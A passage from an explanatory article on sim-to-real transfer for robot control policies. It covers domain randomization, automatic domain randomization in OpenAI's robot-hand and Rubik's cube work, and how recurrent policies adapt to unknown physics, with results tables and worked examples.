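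The better approach depends partly on which errors the policies face in the test. Cha and colleagues compared conventional randomization with this mixture of forces on a 100 kg humanoid. In simulators with parameters drawn from the conventional method's ranges, the conventionally trained policies succeeded 94% of the time and the force-trained ones 82%. Both kinds of policy walked the real robot across a laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat, which the randomized parameters didn't cover, every conventionally trained policy fell, while some of the force-trained ones got across.

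### What a random force cannot imitate

Applying forces to the robot during training changes how it moves but does not prepare the policy for errors in what it senses. If a camera places the puck 2 cm from its true position, the policy will aim at the wrong spot even if it has learned to resist disturbances. Valassakis and colleagues therefore tried a version with sensor noise and delays. On the sliding task, the arm became more cautious and dropped fewer objects, but it never succeeded. On pushing, success fell from 81% to 38%, which contrasts with the large benefit that Peng and colleagues found from observation noise. Valassakis and colleagues suspected that their extra ranges needed more tuning.

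Delay is a harder problem, because a late command produces an error that depends on what the policy itself did a moment ago. A random force has no such connection. A small calculation shows why this matters. Let x be a joint's distance from its target, and suppose that at each step the policy removes a fraction k of it while a random force adds w:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k·xₜ + w

The average squared error is smallest at k = 1, however strong the random forces are, so training with stronger forces will not make this policy correct more gently. If every correction arrives one step late, k multiplies xₜ₋₁ instead of xₜ. With this delay, the policy that is best against random forces, k = 1, turns an initial error of 1 into the sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, which repeats forever. With k = 0.25, the error decays to zero.

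Noisy observations favor gentler corrections. If each reading of x contains random noise as large as w, the best value of k drops to about 0.62, and the delayed joint settles. This may partly explain why observation noise helped so much on the Fetch arm.

Researchers working with real robots mostly agree that delay needs separate treatment. In *HiLo* (2025), Zhang, Weng and colleagues trained a 55 kg humanoid with Campanaro and colleagues' mixture of forces, but argued that it "fails to account for the response delay" of leg motors carrying a heavy upper body. They added a random lag by blending each new command with the previous one in varying proportions. They didn't report a test with the forces alone, so their success doesn't show that the lag was necessary. Cha and colleagues randomized delays of up to 10 ms in every method they compared, including one that replaced random forces with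 the outputs of random neural networks. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that joint friction and actuator delay were the two indispensable parameters to randomize on a small two-legged robot.

Campanaro and colleagues, however, argue that random torques partly mimic delay, since a push against the motion makes a joint reach its target later. Their project page describes a test in which a force-trained policy walked at 0.5 m/s with up to 20 ms of added delay, twice what they had measured on the robot, and succeeded every time. The test covered one moderate gait on a four-legged robot, and the policy's inputs included a history of joint errors from which it might have detected the lag.

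In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), a drone flew through narrow gaps about equally well whether or not training randomized the delay parameters, provided that training also included random forces and a randomized response to commands. But the engineers had already calibrated the delay parameters, so the simulator included a realistic delay even when those parameters were not randomized.

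## Automatic domain randomization: OpenAI's robot hand

Valassakis and colleagues spent several days setting the randomization ranges for one robot arm by hand. Setting them for a robot hand is harder because it has more joints and touches an object in many places at once. OpenAI spent months on this tuning for a project it published in 2018. A year later, it replaced much of the manual work with automatic domain randomization (ADR), an algorithm that widens the ranges as the policy succeeds.

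### A block turned with hand-set ranges

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand whose motors move the joints by pulling tendons. Each time the policy brought the block within 0.4 radians (about 23°) of a target orientation, it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. *DeXtreme* (2022) kept the task and the 0.4-radian threshold but used a different hand in an open laboratory. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulation as still the main method for turning objects in the hand.

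About 12 times a second, the recurrent policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block from a motion-capture system and output a change in angle for each of 20 joint commands. The hand also had touch and joint sensors, but Andrychowicz and colleagues left them out of the policy's inputs because they could not simulate the sensors' errors well.

OpenAI first calibrated the simulator by recording the real fingers moving for a few minutes, replaying the same commands in simulation and adjusting 264 simulator parameters until the simulated joint angles roughly matched the real ones. Many of the training ranges were centred on these calibrated values. Friction varied by up to 30% either way, masses by up to 50% and the block's size by up to 5%, while joint damping ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its calibrated value.

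Calibration could not fix everything, because the simulated hand had no tendons and its fingertips were rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore added rough imitations of the missing effects, including tendon slack, noise in the commands, brief losses of motion-capture markers, and random pushes on the block. In each episode, every motor also had a 50% chance of responding one step (80 ms) late.

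The policy averaged 43.4 targets in simulation and 18.8 on the real hand, where the ten trials ranged from 1 target to the maximum of 50. To find out what the randomization contributed, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained four more policies, each without part of it. They alternated between the policies on the hand so that wear would affect them all equally.

| Left out of training | Mean targets, real | Median, real |
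|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8 | 13 |
| Observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Physical parameters | 3.5 | 2 |
| Slack, delays, pushes and similar effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| All of these | 1.1 | 0 |

Imitating physical effects missing from the simulator mattered as much as randomizing masses and frictions. Observation noise mattered little, although it had been among the most important ingredients in Peng and colleagues' puck task. This is likely in part because the motion capture was very accurate. When cameras located the block instead, leaving out the noise cut the mean number of consecutive successes from 15.2 to 5.9, but with only ten trials per condition, the drop could be due to chance.

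Randomization made training much slower. Without it, the policy learned the task in about 3 years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours of training. Reaching the same level with everything randomized took about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours of training. The randomization ranges also suited one object. With an eight-sided prism, a policy given further training averaged 7.8 targets, and with a sphere the hand managed only a few turns in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested that the sphere was difficult because they had not randomized anything related to rolling.

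### How ADR moves the edges of a range

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, the 2019 paper that introduced ADR, gives every randomized parameter its own lower and upper edge. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set both edges of every parameter to the calibrated value, so that training begins in a single simulator.
2. In half of the episodes, draw every parameter from its current range and train the policy as usual.
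3. In the other half, choose one parameter at random and fix it at its lower or upper edge. Draw the rest from their ranges, run the policy, and record how many targets it reaches. These episodes also serve as training data.
4. When an edge has m = 240 recorded episodes, average them and clear the record.
5. If the average is at least 20 targets, move that edge outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move the edge inwards by 0.02. Otherwise leave it where it is.

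The edges belong to an internal number λ, which a formula converts into a physical quantity. For sliding friction the formula is

x = x₀ · e^λ

where x₀ is the calibrated friction, so λ = 0 means no change and each step of 0.02 changes the friction by about 2%. Suppose x₀ = 1. The averages in the following example are invented, but the rule and its settings are OpenAI's.

| Edge tested | Average over 240 episodes | Decision | New range of λ | New range of friction |
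|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, λ = 0 | 23 | Widen | 0 to 0.02 | 1.000 to 1.020 |
| Upper, λ = 0.02 | 21 | Widen | 0 to 0.04 | 1.000 to 1.041 |
| Lower, λ = 0 | 22 | Widen | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.980 to 1.041 |
| Upper, λ = 0.04 | 16 | Keep | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.980 to 1.041 |
| Upper, λ = 0.04 | 9 | Narrow | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.980 to 1.020 |

The last two rows have the same friction but different results, which can happen because the ranges of the other parameters also keep changing. If the block's mass has started to vary more between the two tests, the policy may fail at a friction it could handle before.

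At this pace, friction can reach twice its calibrated value only after 35 successful tests at the upper edge, or 8,400 episodes. OpenAI capped the edge at λ = 4, which would allow about 55 times the calibrated friction.

With ADR, engineers don't have to guess how wide each range should be, but they still choose which parameters to vary, how λ translates into physical units, and what counts as success. The block's size, for example, follows x₀ · e^(0.15λ), so the same step in λ changes the size far less than it changes friction.

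The rule also uses no measurements of the real robot after the initial calibration. The range of a parameter that hardly affects the task can keep widening throughout training, while the range of one that makes the task much harder stays narrow, even if engineers are very unsure of its true value. Success at the edges of the ranges therefore shows how much variation the policy can handle, but the real robot may still lie outside them. The test also doesn't check the corners, where several parameters are extreme at once. A policy might average 20 targets at the highest friction and 20 with the heaviest block, yet drop a heavy block whenever the friction is also high.

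### Measuring how wide the ranges are

To compare training ranges with many parameters, OpenAI used a single number, the ADR entropy:

H = (1/d) · Σ ln(uᵢ − lᵢ)

Here d is the number of edge-controlled parameters, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper edges of the i-th parameter's range. The entropy H is the average logarithm of the range widths, measured in nats per dimension, so e^H is their geometric mean. A negative entropy means that this mean is below 1.

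OpenAI's best block policy had an entropy of 0.393, and its policy trained with the 2018 ranges had −0.348. The ratio of the average widths is

e^(0.393 − (−0.348)) = e^0.741 ≈ 2.1

so the ADR ranges were about 2.1 times as wide on geometric average. If the range for sliding friction had exactly the average width, the highest friction would be 4.4 times the lowest under ADR and twice the lowest under the 2018 ranges. The true ratio of widths may be larger than 2.1, because the figure for the 2018 ranges is only an upper bound. OpenAI obtained it by freezing the policy and letting ADR widen the ranges until they stopped changing.

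An average can hide big differences between parameters. The ranges that ADR reached for the block show how far some of them moved.

| Parameter | Hand-set, 2018 | End of ADR training |
|---|---|---|
| Block size | 0.95 to 1.05 times default | 4.6 to 6.4 cm (0.84 to 1.16 times the average) |
| Block mass | 0.5 to 1.5 times default | 23 to 179 g (0.29 to 2.3 times the average) |
| Time between actions | 81 to 88 ms on average | 50 to 150 ms |
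| Gravity | Typical shift of 0.4 m/s² along each axis | 6 to 14 m/s² |

OpenAI trained the policy in simulators that varied more than real laboratories do, with gravity set to values such as 6 or 14 m/s². It hypothesized that if the simulators differ enough, a recurrent policy can't learn a separate solution for each and has to use its memory to adapt to whichever one it is in.

### Results on the block

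OpenAI tested each policy on the block task in ten trials on the physical hand, with a maximum of 50 targets per trial. It also ran each policy through 500 simulated trials, drawing the parameters from ranges similar to those used in 2018.

| Policy | Training time | Entropy | Mean, simulated | Mean, real | Median, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | – | – | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
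| 2018 policy, re-run in 2019 | – | – | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 2018 ranges, newly trained | 13.8 days | −0.348 or less | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR Small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR Medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR Large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR XL | Longer | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR XXL | Longer | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The second row shows that a policy transferred zero-shot can perform much worse after changes to the robot's hardware. The same network that had averaged 18.8 the year before averaged 4.0 on the 2019 set-up. In between, OpenAI had extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist, replaced the devices that keep the tendons tight and lowered the limits on motor torque. It had also changed the simulator, which can explain the fall in the simulated score but not the one on the robot, since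 a finished policy no longer uses the simulator. OpenAI did not test the hardware changes one by one, so nobody knows which of them lowered the robot's score. Each looks like an improvement, and several made the hand more reliable, but the policy had learned to control the hand as it was before the changes.

A new policy trained in the updated simulator with the 2018 ranges did not solve the problem, scoring 42.5 in simulation but 2.7 on the robot. ADR Large, with the same network design, training settings and computing time, scored 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the robot. The simulated scores ranked the two policies in the wrong order, partly because the test drew simulators from the ranges the first policy had trained on. The fivefold difference on the robot is unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten trials per policy.

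This is the cleanest evidence for ADR, but it compares ADR with hand-set ranges that OpenAI acknowledged it had not retuned for the new hardware. In 2018, a policy trained with those ranges reached 18.8 targets on the hand they were made for, more than ADR Large achieved on the new hand. The result therefore supports ADR as a way to avoid retuning, but does not show whether its ranges beat carefully tuned ones. ADR also varied properties that the 2018 ranges did not, such as tendon stiffness, and added a new kind of disturbance. Some of its advantage may come from these additions rather than from the way the ranges grew.

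In the ADR rows, policies trained with wider ranges transferred better, but they also trained for longer. Small, Medium and Large are the same policy at three points in one run, so Large had both the widest ranges and the most training of the three. XL and XXL came from separate runs that lasted much longer and used more computing power, whereas the two-week policies used a quarter of OpenAI's usual scale. XXL's ranges were only about 9% wider than XL's on geometric average, yet its mean was twice as high. The wider ranges seem unlikely to explain all of that difference. More training probably helped, and with ten trials per policy, part of the difference may be luck.

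OpenAI also used ADR to train the network that located the block in camera images. ADR moved the edge of a range outwards when at least 70% of the network's estimates fell within 5° and 5 mm of the true values, and inwards when no more than 30% did. Compared with hand-set ranges, ADR reduced the average error on real images only slightly, from 5.19° to 5.09° in orientation and from 8.5 to 7.9 mm in position. Hand-set ranges were evidently still adequate for images, though not for physics.

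### Growing the ranges gradually

ADR produces wide ranges and also an order of training, from one simulator to many. To separate their effects, OpenAI trained a policy from scratch on each set of ranges from ADR Small, Medium, Large and XL, with the ranges fixed from the start. Each policy trained for as long as a normal ADR run.

The ADR run improved much faster than any policy trained with fixed ranges, and wider fixed ranges slowed learning more. Jakobi had run into the same difficulty with evolved controllers. A policy early in training that drops the block in nearly every simulator learns little about which actions are better, but one that can already turn the block under normal gravity needs only a small adjustment when gravity becomes slightly stronger.

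All of these tests took place in simulation. They show that widening the ranges gradually saves computing time, but not that it gives a better policy on the robot once both policies are fully trained.

### A better model of the tendons

Before training the ADR policies, OpenAI also corrected its simulator's model of the fingers. In each finger except the thumb, one motor drives the last two joints. The 2018 simulator moved both joints by about the same amount with every command, but on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first, as in a human finger. This mismatch was structural, because no choice of masses or frictions could have reproduced the real motion. OpenAI added a passive tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers and fitted the new model to recordings of the real fingers.

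It tested the change on a simplified Rubik's cube in which only two faces could turn. Over ten real trials, a policy from the old simulator averaged 4.8 face rotations. A policy from the new one averaged 14.3 and needed about a fifth fewer steps per rotation. The new simulator combined the tendon model with fresh calibration, and the test didn't separate their effects. Still, the improvement is comparable in size to those from randomization. Both policies in the equal-time block comparison used the new simulator, so the tendon model doesn't explain ADR's advantage there.

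### Random networks as disturbances

ADR can widen only the ranges of things that are in the simulator. For everything else, OpenAI added a second neural network that interfered with the hand. Nobody trained this network. The program filled it with random weights at the start of each episode and kept them fixed until the end. The network received the positions of the fingertips and the cube, and its output altered the policy's commands:

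executed command = (1 − α) · policy's command + α · network's command

For example, with α = 0.1, if the policy commands 0.5 and the random network outputs −1, the hand executes 0.35. The same kind of network also pushed and twisted the object, with strength β. ADR treated α and β like any other parameters and raised them as the policy improved.

Unlike the random forces in the pushing experiments, these disturbances can imitate a lasting error, because a random network with fixed weights responds the same way whenever the fingers and object return to the same position. One finger may pull left every time it closes during an episode, much as it would with a stiff tendon. A policy with memory could also detect such a pattern and compensate for it, which it can't do with forces that change unpredictably at every step.

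OpenAI compared random networks with plain random disturbances and with adversaries trained to make the policy fail. It reported that the random networks transferred best to a second set of simulators, but gave no figures and no comparison on the real hand. It attributed the result to the trained adversaries being less varied, though stronger.

### The Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is harder to simulate than a block because its 26 outer pieces slide, press and catch on one another. In OpenAI's model, the pieces had a total of 66 degrees of freedom. The simulated cube jammed too easily with perfectly sharp edges, so OpenAI bevelled them by 1.4 mm. OpenAI made only a rough attempt to match the friction of a real cube and relied on ADR to cover the remaining differences.

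The policy could be instructed either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube so that another face was on top. In each real trial, the hand started with a solved cube and tried to scramble it in a fixed sequence of 26 turns and 17 flips. This is as difficult as solving the scrambled cube, and it spared the team from scrambling a cube correctly before every trial. OpenAI called a trial half complete after 22 instructions, 15 of them turns, and fully complete after all 43. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one instruction.

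Most tests used a modified toy cube with internal sensors that measured the angles of its faces, while cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation.

| Policy | Face angles from | Entropy | Mean instructions | Half complete | Fully complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 ranges | Sensors in the cube | −0.569 or less | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR | Sensors in the cube | −0.084 | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
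| ADR XL | Sensors in the cube | 0.467 | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR XXL | Sensors in the cube | 0.479 | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR XXL | Cameras | 0.479 | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The success rates are rough estimates, since with two successes in ten trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. One XXL trial stopped at 42 instructions, one short of the full sequence, and two reached exactly the 22 that counted as half. The full sequence was also unusually hard, since only about three arrangements of the cube need as many as 26 quarter turns to solve.

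Only the first two rows compare policies with equal training, about two weeks each, and neither policy came close to completing half of the sequence. The gap between 1.8 and 3.8 instructions is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for ADR at equal training is therefore much weaker on the cube than on the block, and the successes on the cube came from policies with far more training.

That training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. It generated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, 130 times as much as the 2018 block policy had needed. OpenAI kept improving the simulator, ADR itself and the network while training continued. When it changed the network's design, it first trained the new version to imitate the old one, because starting again would have lost weeks or months of progress. This was a practical way to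 get a working policy, but it means that nobody can attribute the final result to any one ingredient or say how much training a fresh run with the finished method would need.

The XXL policy could still turn and flip the cube when the team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which had been included in training. OpenAI did not measure success rates under these conditions, so the tests show that the policy could tolerate them at least some of the time, but not how much its performance dropped.

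### The dispute over "solving" the cube

OpenAI announced the work on October 15, 2019, in a post that began by describing neural networks trained "to solve the Rubik's Cube". A conventional program, not the networks, worked out which faces to turn. It used Kociemba's algorithm, which involves no learning, and passed the moves to the policy one at a time. The Washington Post nevertheless ran a headline saying that the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its own", as The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* recounts.

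The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post misleading. According to Design News' *Rubik's Cube-Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, the chief complaint was the use of an existing algorithm. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he was saddened by "bad faith criticism". Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases".

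Liang and Kurenkov point out in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that both OpenAI's post and its paper disclosed the division of labour. The post, also titled *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, credits Kociemba's algorithm with "picking the solution steps", and the paper describes the problem as one of "sensing and control, *not* finding the solution sequence". The title and opening line still invited the misunderstanding. Which program chose the moves doesn't matter for the question of transfer, because the hand had to carry out the same turns and flips either way.

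*Cube Controversy* records another objection, more important for transfer, that the cube contained electronic sensors. OpenAI's publicized success rates, 60% for scrambles needing 15 turns and 20% for the hardest ones, came from that cube. When the same policy had to rely on cameras for the face angles, using an ordinary cube with a corner cut out of each centre sticker, it completed half of the sequence in two of ten trials and never completed all of it.

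## How a policy with memory adapts to an unknown robot

OpenAI hypothesized that its recurrent policy used memory to adjust to whichever hand it was controlling. The network's weights stay fixed while it runs on the robot, so any such adjustment, called implicit adaptation, must come from the contents of its memory. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) also distinguishes adaptation stored in context from adaptation stored in weights.

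### What earlier actions reveal

In the push example, ξ is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, and a push of strength a has a loss of (a − ξ)². If the robot pushes ten times with the same ξ, the best policy without memory uses a = 0.1 every time, for an expected total loss of 10 × 0.09 = 0.90. A policy with memory starts with the same push, but it can infer ξ from the result and set a = ξ for the other nine. Those nine pushes have zero loss, so the expected total is 0.09. If ξ is 1, the totals are 8.1 without memory and 0.81 with it.

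In some systems, control is impossible without memory. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a small example:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

Without control, the magnitude of x grows by 10% at every step. A memoryless linear controller sets u = k·x, so x shrinks only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. This requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1 for the first system and between 0.1 and 2.1 for the second, so no single k works for both. The rule uₜ = −0.21·xₜ₋₁, which uses one remembered value, stabilizes both. Starting from 1, x becomes 1.1, 1.00, 0.87 and 0.75 in the first system and −1.1, 1.00, −0.87 and 0.75 in the second.

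### Why training rewards inference

On a real robot, one observation is seldom enough to determine ξ. Suppose the robot can't see the results of its pushes but receives reports of ξ that are right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that ξ = 1 rises from 0.10 to 0.31 after one report of 1, to 0.64 after two and to 0.88 after three. As before, the best push equals this probability.

The policy learns to use its history through training, so nobody has to program Bayes' rule into it. The training program draws a ξ from the distribution of simulators, which serves as the prior, then runs an episode and rewards low costs. In 88% of the training episodes that begin with three reports of 1, ξ is 1, so a push of 0.88 has the lowest average cost after that history. Training moves the network towards this push without giving it ξ or a probability.

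Researchers call this meta-learning. Training slowly changes the weights over many simulators, producing a network whose memory learns quickly within one. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes this as turning probabilistic inference into curve fitting, with the memory state summarizing the evidence so far. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on prediction and gambling tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), and found that the trained networks behaved much like the Bayes-optimal solution and had a similar computational structure. This result makes OpenAI's hypothesis plausible but doesn't confirm it, because controlling a robot hand is far more complicated than these tasks.

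### A bound on what the policy loses

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how much such a policy can lose by starting without knowledge of ξ. They treat the simulator as a set of environments with the same states, actions and rewards but different physics, and assume that the real robot is one of them. Training returns the policy with the highest average return over the set, chosen from all policies that may use the full history. They then define

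gap = (best possible return on the real robot) − (trained policy's return on the real robot)

The gap can't exceed H in an episode of H steps. The table shows how fast the upper bounds on the gap grow with H, leaving out logarithmic factors that multiply √H.

| Set of simulators | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|
| Finite, each pair clearly different somewhere | log³ H |
| Finite, some pairs possibly very similar | √H |
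| Infinite, with enough simulators close to the real robot | √H |

In each case, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. Without memory, the policy can't identify its environment, and in the worst case its total loss grows in proportion to H, as in the push example.

The proof for clearly different simulators starts from a hand-designed policy. This policy tries actions whose outcomes differ between the simulators, rules out those that don't fit, and then does whatever is best in the one that remains. Suppose it loses at most C in each of the M simulators. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most C. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in any single simulator is at most M × C. The factor M appears because training maximizes the average return, so a large loss in one simulator can be offset by good performance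 in the others.

These bounds describe growth and don't give usable numbers for a particular robot. For a finite set with similar pairs, the bound is proportional to

D · √(M³ · H · log(MH))

where D, the diameter, limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. With M = 10, D = 10 and a constant of 1, this falls below the trivial limit of H only after about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at 50 steps a second.

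Real robots can also break the assumptions. The real system may not be in the set. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points to payload and friction changes that fall outside the randomized distribution. The finite-diameter assumption can fail too, because a hand that drops its cube can't pick it up again. A mistake made while the policy is still gathering evidence can then ruin the rest of the episode. Chen and colleagues prove that without a finite diameter, the gap can grow in proportion to H.

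These bounds also assume finitely many states and actions. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds of this kind require at least a finite set of actions, whereas robot commands are usually continuous.

Finally, the theorem assumes that training finds the best history-dependent policy, which nobody can guarantee for a large recurrent network. For linear systems, Fujinami and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training finds the best linear controller with a fixed length of memory, provided that the sampled systems are similar enough and training starts from a reasonably good controller that already stabilizes them all. They find this starting controller by gradually lengthening the memory.

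### Disturbing the memory of a simulated hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* tests in simulation whether OpenAI's policy adapts. In each of 10,000 trials, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. OpenAI disturbed the trials after the 10th and 30th flips and recorded how long each flip took and how often the policy failed. It averaged the times only over trials that reached all 50 flips. Including trials that ended early because of difficult physics would have made the later flips look faster even if the policy had not adapted.

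In undisturbed trials, the time per flip fell over the first few flips and settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. Failures were also most common early. Both results suggest adaptation, but the first flip starts from a random cube position, whereas later ones start from a grip that has just worked. The better starting position probably explains part of the 1.6-second drop.

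The policy may instead have learned one cautious way of flipping that works in most simulators, using its memory only to smooth noisy readings and estimate speeds from successive positions. Some of OpenAI's three disturbances test this explanation better than others.

Erasing the policy's memory partway through a trial made the next flip slower, even though the hand and cube were unchanged. The slowdown was much smaller than the one at the start of a trial, and failures stayed close to zero. The memory evidently contains something useful, but the slower flip doesn't show whether that is information about the robot or just recent observations used to filter out noise, since erasing the memory would remove either.

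OpenAI also changed the physics by redrawing all the randomized parameters, and left the memory intact. Flips became slower and then sped up again, and failures were more common than when OpenAI erased the memory. If the memory only filtered noise, it should have kept working after the change. OpenAI's interpretation is that the policy kept making movements suited to the old physics. Some of the extra failures may have happened because the new physics was harder, since trials that had lasted ten flips probably had easier physics than the new draws. But this can't explain why flips sped up again, because OpenAI averaged the times over a fixed set of trials and the physics stayed constant between disturbances.

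When a random joint was stuck from the start, flips kept getting faster and failures rarer over all 50 flips, which took more than three minutes. A filter for sensor noise should settle much sooner, so this is the strongest evidence against the rival explanation that the memory only filters noise. When the joint stopped working partway through, failures jumped and then declined, but performance never matched that of trials in which the joint was stuck throughout. OpenAI suggested that the memory had partly locked in information about the intact hand, or that the policy had less time to adapt to the broken one.

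Tests with face rotations gave similar results. For the real hand, OpenAI reported only impressions, for example that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial.

### Reading the physics from the memory

OpenAI also trained a small network to predict, from the policy's memory state alone, whether a simulator parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, its accuracy was close to chance. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size but only 50 to 60% for its mass. The block policy's memory contained more information about mass, perhaps because that policy tossed the block around, while the Rubik's cube policy moved the cube more deliberately.

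A second version of the test divided the range of sizes into eight equal classes, so random guessing corresponds to 3 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and levelled off at around 2 bits, as if the memory had narrowed eight equally likely classes to four. This is a rough estimate of size, but it may be enough for the task.

Policies trained with wider ranges had more informative memories. After 4.8 seconds, the guesses about block size were right 68% of the time for ADR Small, 75% for Medium, 79% for Large and 83% for XL. Longer training may explain part of this improvement, as it may for the results on the real hand.

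A successful guess shows that the information is in the memory, but not that the policy uses it. In the two-system example above, the controller remembers the previous value of x. Comparing it with the current value reveals a, because x keeps its sign in one system and flips it in the other. A decoder could therefore identify the system perfectly, even though the controller applies the same fixed rule to both and never estimates a. Similarly, a robot hand's memory could reveal the cube's size, because fingers gripping a larger cube are farther apart. Testing whether randomization makes a policy store such information requires comparing it with a policy trained without randomization.

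### A comparison on a walking robot

Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) made that comparison with the two-legged robot Cassie in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*. They trained ten recurrent policies with 61 randomized parameters and ten without randomization. On the real robot, all ten randomized policies walked for at least 40 seconds, but only two of the others did. Memoryless policies trained with randomization shook so much that the team did not risk testing them fully. This is clearer evidence for combining memory with randomization than the puck experiment, where the recurrent policy's lead could have been due to chance.

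They then trained decoders to recover the physics from the policies' memories. For most parameters, randomization made no difference to the decoders' accuracy. The exception was the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass, which the decoder located to within 1.77 mm on average with randomization and 2.99 mm without.

Siekmann and colleagues concluded that the policies had become robust to changes in joint mass and damping, whereas the pelvis's range was too wide for one way of walking. Both explanations may therefore be right, for different parameters of the same robot. In the push example, there would be little to gain from identifying ξ if its range were narrower. If ξ could only be 0 or 0.1, with the same probabilities as before, the best memoryless push would have an average cost of 0.0009, one hundredth of the original. However, nobody altered the pelvis information in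 the memory to see whether the robot walked differently, so the evidence that the policies used it is indirect.

### Estimating the parameters explicitly

If knowing ξ would help a policy, engineers can train part of the network to estimate it, since the simulator provides the true value during training. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for four-legged robots, estimates a compressed form of this information from the robot's recent motion.

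*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit estimation with ordinary memory. The method builds on DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns a recurrent model of its surroundings and trains the policy on the model's predictions. The method adds a separate LSTM that estimates the hidden parameters and passes its estimates to both the model and the policy. The table gives average scores on five simulated tasks.

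| Task | Hidden parameter | Ordinary memory | Explicit estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on two legs | Friction | 716 | 766 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | Mass | 289 | 563 |
| Throwing a ball | Mass | 706 | 789 |
| Sorting objects by weight | Mass | 168 | 555 |
| Moving a point to a target | Motor strength | 488 | 670 |
| Mean | | 473 | 669 |

The biggest gain was in sorting, where the robot had to put heavy objects on the left and light ones on the right. A cautious compromise can't solve it because the correct side depends on the hidden mass. In throwing, which leaves only a few steps to estimate the mass, a standard algorithm without the estimator outscored both, with 946.

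One of their variants trained DreamerV2's existing memory to predict the hidden parameters, with no separate estimator, and did not pass the estimates to the policy. Its mean score was 442, no better than plain DreamerV2's. Putting more information about ξ into the memory was evidently not enough to improve the policy's actions.

The evidence comes only from simulation, with three training runs per method, and the pendulum results varied widely between runs. Rapid Motor Adaptation averaged only 369, but Byrd and colleagues suspect that it needed more than the 2 million training steps each method received. An explicit estimator depends on the simulator's list of parameters, so it may fail under structural mismatch. Byrd and colleagues acknowledge this problem for walking robots.

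*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOUT, a system that adapts without naming the physical parameters. It keeps a short list of numbers that both a policy and a prediction network use. After each attempt, it compares the predicted outcome with the real one and adjusts these numbers to reduce the error, leaving the network weights fixed. The tasks included sliding a brick with unknown friction and pushing a bar with an unknown centre of mass. On all five main tasks, a policy that received its past attempts as input needed fewer tries than one that didn't, and SCOUT needed the fewest. These results support giving a policy its history, and suggest that using explicit prediction errors to adapt makes more efficient use of that history.

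### Memory that lasts through a fall

Most walking policies use only a few hundred milliseconds of history. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with a memory that lasts many seconds and continues after a fall. The transformer trained on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. Training maximized the total reward over several attempts, so a fall could be worthwhile if it helped the next attempt.

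The policy was tested on simulated versions of ten real robots that were not used in training, and its progress towards a target was scored from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Long memory | 0.96 |
| Long memory, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Memory of 64 steps, with the robot's body layout as an input | 0.78 |
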